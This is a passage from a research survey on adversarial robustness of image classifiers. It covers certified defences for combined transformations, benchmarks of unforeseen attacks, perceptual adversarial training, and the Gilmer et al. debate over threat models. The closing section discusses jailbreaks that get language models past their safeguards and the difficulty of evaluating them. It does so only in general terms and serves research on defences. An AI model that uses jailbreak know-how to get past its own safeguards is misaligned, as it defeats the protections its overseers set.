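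*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) uses similar pictures to define the set of changes a certificate covers. For each image, the method finds the 500 nearest pictures in a collection and the main directions in which they differ. It then adds noise only along those directions, in proportion to the variation along each. The certified region is an ellipsoid, longest in the directions where the neighbours differ most. When classifying whether celebrities were smiling, the method certified 92% of images at a noise level of σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for standard smoothing.

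The two percentages refer to different regions, so the higher one is not a stronger guarantee. The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 of a photograph's many thousands of dimensions and has no thickness in the rest, so even faint pixel noise can take an image outside it.

Another problem with using the certificate against an attacker is that the proof keeps the noise fixed in the shape computed for the original image. A system that receives an altered image has to find that image's own neighbours, which may give a different shape. Standard smoothing avoids this by using the same noise for every image. Niazi and colleagues aim at natural variation rather than attacks, and their certificates suit that purpose better.

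A perceptual distance could also define the set of images a certificate covers, provided that small pixel changes could not distort it as they can distort LPIPS. LipSim (Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2023) computes its representation of an image with a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. This protects the distance from small pixel attacks, but it does not certify any classifier over the images that are close under that distance. A classifier built on LipSim's representation could have such a certificate, but it would be useful only if people also judged those images to be similar.

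### Why separate guarantees do not add up

Suppose a classifier has one certificate for rotations of up to 30 degrees and another for brightness changes of up to 40%. A picture that is both rotated and brightened belongs to neither set. The classifier might, for example, make a mistake whenever

(angle / 30°) + (brightness change / 40%) > 1.2.

Neither the rotation nor the brightness change can bring the sum above 1 on its own, so both certificates are true. Combining a 20-degree rotation with a 30% brightness change brings the sum to 1.42, and the classifier fails.

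With smoothing, the separate guarantees apply to different classifiers. One votes over random blurs and another over random brightness changes, and Li, Weber and colleagues also trained them differently. No single classifier has all the guarantees in their table.

A certificate for a combination needs a proof about both parameters together. For rotation with brightness changes of up to b and an additional pixel perturbation of l2 size up to r, Li, Weber and colleagues add both pixel noise (σ) and brightness noise (σ_b), and require

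R > √( (M + r)² + (σ/σ_b)² · b² ).

If M is 1, σ is 0.5, and σ_b and b are both 0.2, rotation alone requires a radius above 1, and rotation with brightness requires one above 1.12. The additional cost is small, and so was the loss of certified accuracy in the experiments:

| Combination | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 30.4% |
| … and brightness ±20% | 61.4% | 26.8% |
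| … and an l2 perturbation of up to 0.05 | 55.2% | 26.6% |

They also certified a combination of four resolvable changes: blur, shift, brightness and contrast. The ranges had to be narrower than for each change alone. On ImageNet they certified 32.8% of images for blurs of strength up to 10, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and changes of up to 20% in brightness and contrast.

Combining two transformations that both involve interpolation is harder, because the numbers of samples multiply. If rotation and scaling each needed 556 samples, the pair would need about 309,000, each with its own vote. The smoothing experiments paired rotation or scaling with brightness, but not with each other. DeepG can handle both in a single set of linear bounds, but only over tiny ranges. On CIFAR-10, Balunović and colleagues certified 54.4% of correctly classified images for rotations of up to 1 degree, combined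 with changes of up to 1% in scale and contrast and 0.001 in brightness, which is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

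## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to kinds not trained for?

A defender can train or certify a classifier only against changes that somebody has thought of, but an attacker may use others. Researchers call an attack unforeseen if its kind played no part in training or designing the defence. Robustness to one kind of change often carries over partly to another, but for some pairs of changes, no classifier can be robust to both.

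### A task in which two kinds of robustness conflict

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) analyses an artificial task with two classes, −1 and +1. Each example consists of one informative number, x₀, and many weak ones. The informative number equals the label y with a high probability, say 95%. Each of the d weak numbers follows a bell curve with a mean of yη and a standard deviation of 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02, so a single weak number is almost useless for predicting the label. The sum of all 10,000 predicts it well, because it averages 200 for class +1 and −200 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 100.

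One classifier could use only the sign of x₀. If x₀ is 1, an l-infinity attacker who can change each number by at most 0.04 cannot make it negative, so the classifier is robust to this attack. But an l1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can use all of it on x₀ and change 1 to −1.

Another classifier could use only the sign of the sum. The l1 attacker can move the sum by at most 2, which hardly matters. The l-infinity attacker can subtract 0.04 from each of the 10,000 weak numbers, which turns a typical sum of 200 into −200.

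No other way of combining x₀ with the weak numbers avoids this problem. Suppose the l-infinity attacker changes examples of class +1 so that their weak numbers look like class −1, while x₀ still looks like class +1. Then suppose the l1 attacker flips x₀ in examples of class −1, so that it looks like class +1 while the weak numbers still look like class −1. The two groups now have the same distribution, so whatever share of the first group a classifier gets right, it gets the same share of the second group wrong. The same is true when the classes are swapped. The classifier's accuracies against the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, and on average it does no better than guessing.

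Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts. They arrange the numbers in a grid and let the attacker move x₀ to any of N positions. With shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, N is 49. A classifier could add up the values at all 49 positions to include x₀, but the noise in the other 48 would outweigh it. The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N.

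The theorems hold for every classifier, including certified ones, but only on this kind of data. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that similar conflicts may also be common with real photographs, which are far more complicated.

### The cost of training on several kinds

They also measured the conflict on real images. They trained a single network by generating one adversarial example of each kind for every training image and using the worst. The table compares this network with others that were each trained against one kind of attack. The last column gives the single network's accuracy when the attacker may choose the most damaging kind for each image.

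| Images and attacks | Specialists | One network, each attack | One network, any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: l-infinity, l1, l2 | 91%, 79%, 72% | 72%, 63%, 56% | 52% |
| MNIST: l-infinity, rotation and shift | 91%, 95% | 90%, 86% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10: l-infinity (4/255), l1 | 71%, 66% | 66%, 63% | 61% |

Training one network against several kinds of attack usually lowers its accuracy under attack by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the loss is much larger on MNIST with three norms. Part of the reason is that networks trained against l-infinity attacks learn to ignore pixel values below about 0.3 in their first layer, so small changes to the black background have no effect. The gradient there is zero, which gives gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks no direction to follow. A network trained only against l-infinity attacks had 78% accuracy under a gradient-based l2 attack, but 14% under an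 l2 attack that uses no gradients. A weak attack can therefore make robustness appear to carry over from one norm to another when it doesn't.

An attacker can also combine different kinds of change, for instance by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. This lowered the accuracy of the MNIST network trained on both kinds from 84% to 63%, and that of its CIFAR-10 counterpart from 66% to 56%. Combining l-infinity and l1 changes lowered accuracy by only three points.

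Generating every kind of attack for every training image multiplies the computation by the number of kinds. Later methods try to avoid this extra computation or gain more robustness from it. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) merges the norms into one attack that tries a step in each norm and keeps the most damaging one. Madaan and colleagues (2021) train a generator to produce useful noise, and Croce and Hein (2022) briefly retrain a network that is already robust in one norm. All three methods need a list of attacks in advance.

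### Tests with attacks held back from training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposed a benchmark of six attacks that defenders should not train on. The attacks are l1 changes, smooth warps, changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image, and artificial fog, snow and striped "Gabor" noise. The attacker optimises the fog or snowflakes just as an ordinary attacker optimises pixels.

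For each attack, a network's score is

100 × (sum of its accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies that training on that attack achieved).

A score of 100 means that the network does as well as a specialist. The final score is the average over the six attacks. The table shows some of the results on 100 classes of ImageNet:

| Training | Clean accuracy | l-infinity score | Average score, six held-out attacks |
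|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some l-infinity training tripled the score on the held-out attacks. More l-infinity training kept raising the l-infinity score for a while but lowered the held-out score, a drop that would not show up in tests using only l-infinity attacks. Training on l-infinity and l2 together took twice as much computation as training on l2 alone and raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

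For a 2023 version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark, called ImageNet-UA, around eight attacks on all 1,000 classes. They kept the warps, JPEG changes, snow and Gabor noise. The new attacks overlay wood-like rings or coloured polygons, pixelate parts of the picture, or imitate a digital glitch by shifting the colours within horizontal bars. The score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength. A study with human participants was meant to confirm that the pictures keep their meaning at that strength.

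| Model | Clean accuracy | l-infinity 4/255 | Average, eight held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| ViT-base, l-infinity training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-base, l-infinity training | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The best model, DINOv2, had no adversarial training and learned from a very large collection of unlabeled images. ConvNeXt-V2 failed on every image under the l-infinity attack, yet came close to adversarially trained networks on the held-out attacks. General progress in computer vision has thus helped against unforeseen attacks, though it has done little against norm-bounded ones. Adversarial training still helps when the architecture stays the same. An ordinary ConvNeXt scores 9.7%, lower than the adversarially trained one of the same size in the table.

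Combining the two approaches looks promising. On a similar CIFAR-10 benchmark, l-infinity training at 4/255 scored 37.3%, and adding PixMix, which blends training images with patterned pictures, raised this to 45.1%. The method of Madaan and colleagues scored 51.1%. The paper's text compares this with 21.4% for the best single-norm training, but its table lists 45.8% for a network of the same design, so the real gain is probably about five points.

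*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and compared each accuracy with that of a network specialized for that attack. The best average score was 67.8 out of 100, but no network scored above 3.3 on its own worst attack. That means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, while guessing would give 10%. This worst-case measure is harsh because it depends on only one of the 180 attacks. Warps were generally the hardest to resist. Extra training images raised the average but not the worst case, and ResNets with 18 or 34 layers generally did better than those with 50 or 101.

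Neither benchmark appears to have a successor from 2025 or 2026. The best-known public ranking, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), covers l-infinity and l2 attacks, as well as common corruptions such as blur, which no attacker optimises. Researchers still use it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, takes 17 ImageNet classifiers from it and lists their accuracy on clean images and under l-infinity attacks of radius 4/255.

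### Training against a perceptual distance

A defender can try to cover every change that people would hardly notice, instead of listing attacks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi do this in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* with LPIPS, the distance between a neural network's internal representations of two images. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, replaces the norm ball in ordinary adversarial training with an LPIPS ball, the set of all images within LPIPS distance ε of the original.

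Finding the worst image x′ is harder than in a norm ball, because the limit itself depends on a neural network. The attack therefore maximises

margin of the best wrong class − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

where the second term is a fine for exceeding the limit. During training, a faster version of the attack sometimes exceeds the limit slightly, which does no harm there. The distance can come from a separate network, such as AlexNet, or from the network in training.

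The hope is that attacks that look equally strong to people will also have similar LPIPS sizes, so one radius can cover them all. Measured in a norm, their sizes vary so widely that a ball containing all of them would be far too large to train on. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Any of the four" means the attacker chooses the most effective attack for each image, and the last column gives accuracy under the strongest LPIPS attack.

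| Training | Clean | l-infinity 8/255 | l2 1.0 | Warps | Recolouring | Any of the four | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Warps | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, worst of each | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
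| Perceptual (AlexNet) | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual training outperformed training on all four attacks and took a quarter of the time. It also produced better resistance to warps than training specifically against them, but it lowered clean accuracy by 23 points. On 100 ImageNet classes, with JPEG changes as a fifth attack, a perceptually trained network kept 32.5% accuracy against the worst of the five, compared with 12.3% for l2 training and 0.5% for l-infinity training.

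Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that the LPIPS attack is stronger than the held-out ones and contains a large part of them. The test therefore shows that a network trained on a broad set of changes resists narrower sets inside it, which is useful but less surprising than resistance to a new kind of change. The network is also weak within the set it was trained on. The strongest LPIPS attack left it with 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at most 2.4% on ImageNet.

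Later tests with other attacks found a smaller advantage for perceptual training. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues measured 26.2% accuracy with perceptual training and 22.6% with the best norm training. In *MultiRobustBench*, two perceptually trained networks had the best worst-case scores, 3.3 and 3.0.

### When a bound carries over

Dai and colleagues also ask when low error under the changes used in training, the source set S, guarantees low error under a larger target set T. They divide the classifier into a part h that turns the image into a list of features and a final part g that turns the features into scores. The variation of h over a set is the average, over images, of the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions:

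V(h, T) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ].

If the Lipschitz constant of g is at most σ and that of the loss at most ρ, then

average worst loss under T ≤ average worst loss under S + ρ · σ · V(h, T).

Both sets contain the original image. Moving from the original to the worst image in T changes the features by at most the largest distance within T, the scores by at most σ times that distance, and the loss by at most ρσ times that distance. With ρ = 1, σ = 2 and a variation of 0.1, the average worst loss can rise by at most 0.2.

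The defender cannot compute V(h, T), the variation over T, without knowing T. The theory therefore assumes an expansion function, which bounds the variation over T in terms of the variation over the source set S and falls to zero along with it. Such a function need not exist. For example, the MNIST classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues first turns every pixel black or white. On purely black and white digits, its features do not vary under l-infinity changes of 0.3 but do vary when the digit is shifted, so low variation over S does not limit the variation under shifts.

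The theory suggests penalising variation over S during training. Combined with perceptual training, this penalty raised the score on the 100-class ImageNet-UA from 26.2% to 29.5%. It also produced the network whose result in *MultiRobustBench* was 3.3. The gains are small, and a bound on the average loss does not certify robustness for any particular image.

### Which attacks norm training helps against

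In the ImageNet-UA results for ResNet-50, robustness transfers unevenly from one kind of change to another. CutMix, included for comparison, pastes pieces of one training photograph into another and involves no attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary | CutMix | l-infinity training, 8/255 | l2 training, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 78.6% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 3.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
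| Wood rings | 6.3% | 15.5% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 2.5% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Warps | 4.4% | 17.9% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Pixelation | 0.3% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor noise | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Polygons | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Adversarial training against l2 or l-infinity perturbations clearly helps against snow, rings and glitches, but barely helps against Gabor noise and polygons. It helps less against warps than CutMix, which doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training over l-infinity training because its average accuracy under attack is higher, at 13.9% compared with 10.0%. That lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, without which the averages are 10.2% for l2 and 10.4% for l-infinity.

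Training against norm-bounded perturbations can also make a classifier less robust to other kinds of change. Engstrom and colleagues found this when they shifted MNIST digits, and Kang and colleagues found it when they trained with large l-infinity radii. Moderate norm-bounded training is therefore a reasonable start against unknown attacks, but a high l-infinity robustness score is poor evidence of protection against any particular one.

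All of these figures describe empirically robust networks. The *MultiRobustBench* collection contains no certified models, and its rules exclude randomized smoothing by requiring a network to give the same answer every time. The Shadow Attack is the closest evidence on how certified classifiers handle changes too large for a certificate to cover, and it fooled both smoothed and interval-trained classifiers.

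Tramèr and Boneh expected that certifying several kinds of change at once would widen the gap between what researchers can prove and what adversarial training achieves. Later smoothing results are less discouraging for some pairs of changes, such as rotation with brightness changes. Nobody seems to have tested a certified network against a full set of unforeseen attacks.

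## What did Gilmer and colleagues object to, and how were they answered?

In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that most research on defending classifiers against small perturbations had little to do with security. They counted well over fifty recent papers that used the standard game, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a norm ball. Many of these papers called small perturbations a serious danger to commercial systems, but Gilmer's group knew of none that had tried to secure a real system. One of the five authors, Ian Goodfellow, had helped introduce the norm ball as a test of robustness in 2014. The paper includes his objections to some of his co-authors' points.

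Gilmer and colleagues criticised only work that claims to improve security. They did not object to studying small perturbations to learn how networks generalise or how they differ from human vision. Several replies defend such research, so they conflict with the paper less than they seem to.

### Five levels of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit:

| Level | What the attacker may submit | Example |
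|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Getting past a face-recognition blacklist while guards watch |
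| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who watch a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed. They will tolerate cropping, a wide border or a recording filmed off a television screen, so the attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. Someone who posts intimate pictures of another person to harass them also needs the content to stay recognizable, but doesn't need to preserve the exact image.

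At the last three levels, the attacker doesn't start from a given image, so a limit on the distance from an original makes no sense. Spammers design their pictures from scratch, and a banned group that wants to get one member past a camera can choose both the member and the disguise.

The standard game also requires the defender to move first and only once, whereas the operator of a spam filter can collect new spam and retrain. Responding this way is much easier than building one model to withstand every future attack.

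### Does any attacker need an invisible change?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and could attack only with an undetectable change, but they found none. In many cases a subtle attack would be better for the attacker, who could deny it more easily or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who couldn't make a subtle change could still succeed with an obvious one.

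They then went through the examples defence papers used most often. The best known is a stop sign with tiny alterations that make self-driving cars misread it. Someone who wants to cause a crash can instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over, and some junctions that should have a sign never had one, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

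The other examples have similar problems. A driver who alters a number plate to fool a traffic camera may only trigger a human review, whereas a spray that overexposes the photograph defeats the reviewer too. When a machine misreads a forged cheque, the bank will reverse the payment sooner if a teller can see that the amounts don't match. An intruder who has to pass both a camera and a guard needs a disguise that fools the guard.

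Later that year Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, offered ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance as a counterexample. An ad network has to get a particular advertisement past the blocker, so it can't keep trying new ones until one gets through. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so the network can download it and study it in full. The network also doesn't want users to notice any changes to the advertisement. The researchers fooled all seven visual ad detectors they tested. In another attack, one Facebook user's altered picture made a blocker hide a different user's post.

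This is a realistic example of a white-box attacker who has to start from a given image. It is less convincing as an example of an attacker who needs invisible changes. The ad network would prefer them, but an advertisement with a faint visible pattern would still reach its audience. The original claim therefore has to be narrowed: small perturbations are a natural choice for at least one real attacker, but nobody has described an attacker who has no other option. A certified ad-blocker would still be of some use, because it would force ad networks to make larger changes that users might notice.

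### The test set attack

The simplest attack in the 2018 paper is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed made some mistakes on ordinary images, so the attack works on all of them.

This attack often works better on defended classifiers, because many defences increase the error rate on clean images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network is about 95% accurate, so the attacker needs 20 tries on average to find a mistake. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues is 87.3% accurate, which lowers the average to about 8 tries. SortNet, which has the best certified accuracy at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, classifies 54.8% of clean images correctly, so the attacker needs only about 2 tries on average.

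People without special training already do something like this. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that says whether a picture shows a hot dog, posted on Twitter about objects that had fooled it, including a granola bar and a traffic cone. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that any change that increases a classifier's ordinary error should be assumed to make it less secure.

Goodfellow disagreed, arguing that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than how easy they are to find, whether they work repeatedly and whether they fool other models too. His example is the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. It produces one altered image for each original, so together these images occupy no volume in the space of possible images, yet most undefended networks get nearly all of them wrong. A classifier can therefore be trivial to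 attack even if it misclassifies only a tiny share of possible images.

Goodfellow suggested choosing a model according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. In the paper's example, one defence was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attacks of the tested kind made up at least 7.1% of inputs. The same calculation works for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, which keeps 45.8% accuracy under attack. Suppose attacks reduce an ordinary network from 95% to zero, and let a be the share of inputs that are attacks. The two networks are equally accurate when

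0.95 · (1 − a) = 0.873 · (1 − a) + 0.458 · a,

which gives a = 0.14. Above 14% the defended network is the better choice, if all mistakes are equally costly and attackers keep to the norm ball. A spam filter could easily face that many attacks. An app that sorts holiday photographs almost certainly doesn't.

Goodfellow took the argument further in *A Research Agenda* (2019). An attacker's inputs need not be independent, so someone who has found one mistake can submit the same image repeatedly. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 0.5% lengthens the search from 20 tries to 200, but every attempt after that succeeds. Lowering the error rate or the total volume of errors is therefore no defence against this attacker.

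Each argument is right about a different kind of attacker. If a website bans people after their first forbidden upload, the difference between 8 tries and 20 matters a lot, and a defence that increases ordinary error makes the site easier to attack. The difference hardly matters if the attacker can search offline. The claim that more ordinary error means less security is too strong as a general rule, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of a classifier that gives up 40 points of accuracy to gain a certificate.

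### Do ordinary mistakes cause adversarial examples?

Gilmer and colleagues had another reason to concentrate on ordinary error. On some tasks, a classifier that makes any mistakes at all must make one very close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved this for an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first posted as *Adversarial Spheres*. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on.

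Suppose the classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, which has n dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. With 1% error and n = 500, this is 2.33 / 22.4, or 0.10. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 600,000.

In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. Mistakes are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds even 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most of the other points are.

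In one experiment, a network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack that stayed on the spheres still found mistakes, on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The result does not make adversarial examples inevitable, since a second network, whose design suited the task, learned it perfectly and had none. Ordinary networks also seem to fall far short of the limit on real images. For MNIST, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covers 1% of digits and has an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with 0.7% error had an average distance of 1.3. In principle, a network could be about five times as robust without making fewer ordinary mistakes.

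Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a closer connection by measuring errors on noisy images instead of clean ones. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so that the mistakes fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes a mistake with probability μ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest mistake is

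d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, d is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies 5.54 away from the original, so the nearest mistake is more than 20 times closer than the noisy images that revealed it. (Randomized smoothing certifies the same distance for the same error rate, because its worst case is also a flat boundary.)

Although neural networks don't have flat boundaries, attacks on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks found mistakes at roughly the distances the formula gives. For one photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. By the formula, the nearest image with that label should be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. The formula is only a rough guide to the nearest mistake of any kind, since an attack that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024.

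By a related theorem, at least half of the noisy copies lie within d of a mistake, whatever the shape of the boundary. The theorem doesn't directly cover the clean image, but it means that nobody can make noisy images safe from small perturbations without reducing the classifier's errors on those images.

Ford and colleagues recommend testing defences on random noise, which is far easier than searching for the worst perturbation. Several defences that had only disabled gradient-based attacks did no better in noise than undefended networks, so this test would have exposed them. However, the test can miss a real improvement. Mądry's MNIST network resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped with noise and blur but cut accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%.

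Later evidence suggests that ordinary and adversarial mistakes often differ in kind. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used a controlled visual task with practically unlimited training data. The ordinary mistakes lay close to the true boundary between classes, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the attacker could use only images that the task might produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and the remaining ones looked like ordinary mistakes. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, which fits Ford's results.

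### The exchange in *Distill*

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each image in a training set slightly towards a wrong class and labelled it as that class. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog slightly towards "cat" and labelled it "cat". A new network trained only on these images learned to recognise unaltered ones.

The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell the classes apart, even though people can't see them. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conclude that fixing flaws in training will not be enough to remove adversarial examples, because training a network only for accuracy favors the use of such patterns. They do not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. Some come from overfitting, and one commenter had constructed examples of that kind.

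Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer replied in the online journal *Distill* that networks rely on many kinds of superficial patterns, and that sensitivity to small perturbations is only one result of this. They wanted researchers to study a much wider range of changes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues fully agreed that norm-bounded changes are a very small part of what models should withstand. But they were asking whether models use the same features as people, and other kinds of invisible patterns would only strengthen their case.

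Nobody in this exchange argued that the norm ball adequately describes the danger, but the experiment does make it less likely that better ordinary accuracy will also improve robustness. The later model ConvNeXt-V2 is also evidence against this, since it is very accurate on ordinary pictures but fails completely under l-infinity attack.

### A robust network and a straight line

In 2018 Mądry's MNIST network was the most thoroughly tested defence of its kind. Many researchers had tried to break it within its l-infinity bound of 0.3, and nobody had succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues asked how it would do against an attacker who only had to keep the digit readable.

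Their first attack changed only the background around the digit. They counted a pixel as foreground if it lay within two steps, horizontally and vertically combined, of a pixel brighter than 0.7, and the attacker could set every other pixel to any value. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

In the second attack, the attacker drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and tried new lines until the label changed. This required no knowledge of the network. The median number of tries was six.

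A larger norm ball would not help, because one big enough to contain these changes would also contain other digits.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out rules for such tests, and neither attack breaks the defence under those rules. A defence is claimed to work against a stated set of changes, and an attack refutes that claim only if it stays within the set. An attack outside the set can still be important, because it may show that the defence is of little practical use.

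This distinction is fair, but it doesn't invalidate the demonstration. The network did what its designers had claimed, but a content filter built the same way would fail against anyone who could draw a line on an image. The authors had picked an especially favourable case, since MNIST digits have large empty backgrounds and the network had learned to ignore only faint changes. They recommended keeping some families of changes out of training and testing on those, as the ImageNet-UA benchmark later did.

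### Reasons to study small changes without an attacker

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give three reasons for studying defences, and only the first involves a real attacker. Goodfellow was also an author of their paper.

The second reason is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search for the worst case might find it, and if a strong search finds nothing, random events of the same kind are unlikely to cause one. A certificate rules out failures caused by changes inside the ball.

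The third reason is to measure how far machines are from human abilities. A network can be more accurate than people on ordinary images and still do worse than random guessing after changes that people barely notice. This suggests that it reaches its answers very differently from people, which its accuracy on ordinary images would not reveal.

Neither of these reasons contradicts the 2018 paper, which suggests presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security. Goodfellow added a note to the paper that small-norm research is useful basic research and may help security later. A month earlier, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) told an audience that "the norm ball is not the real game", and that every existing certificate was specific to one particular ball.

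The stronger claim is that resisting small perturbations is a minimum requirement for security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call it almost certain that a model which fails against small perturbations will also fail under more realistic threat models. This follows if the realistic attacker can also make small pixel changes, as many digital attackers can, including anyone who may submit any image file. The argument doesn't cover someone who has to put stickers on a stop sign and can't control single pixels. It also may not cover someone who gets one attempt and knows nothing about the model, because they may not find the right perturbation.

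Whether work on small perturbations helps with harder problems is an empirical question. Goodfellow and his co-authors chose the norm ball in 2014 because it made testing easy, since an image close enough to a labelled one can inherit its label. They hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions came from training on the test itself and did not carry over. Later results are more encouraging, since moderate l-infinity training did help against the held-out attacks of Kang and colleagues.

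One of the objections does not apply to certificates. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness is so hard to measure that researchers keep publishing results that others overturn, and they counted 18 defences that proved weaker than reported. They therefore preferred tests on held-out changes, whose results are easier to trust. Because a sound certificate cannot be overturned in this way, certification has produced the most durable results on small perturbations, though certified models have even lower ordinary accuracy than adversarially trained ones.

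### Harder problems since 2018

Much of the field has since turned to large language models, where researchers have mostly dropped the artificial limits on attackers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, and researchers usually let the attacker write anything. This is much closer to what Gilmer's group asked for.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that the shift from image classifiers to language models has made progress harder to achieve and to recognise. Their position paper appeared at ICML in 2026. Anyone can check whether a change to an image is within the bound and the classifier's label is wrong, but somebody has to judge whether a jailbroken model's answer is harmful. Researchers usually leave this to another language model, which may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even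 a useless one. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers often can't repeat each other's experiments.

Principled defences have become harder to build too. Researchers could design certificates for image classifiers because they had precisely defined which changes to an image to consider and what counted as failure. Rando and colleagues see little hope of similar certificates where both definitions are missing. They add that, on evidence from 2024, people still find better jailbreaks than automated searches do. That may not last, since AI agents have already broken some of the image defences in *AutoAdvExBench*.

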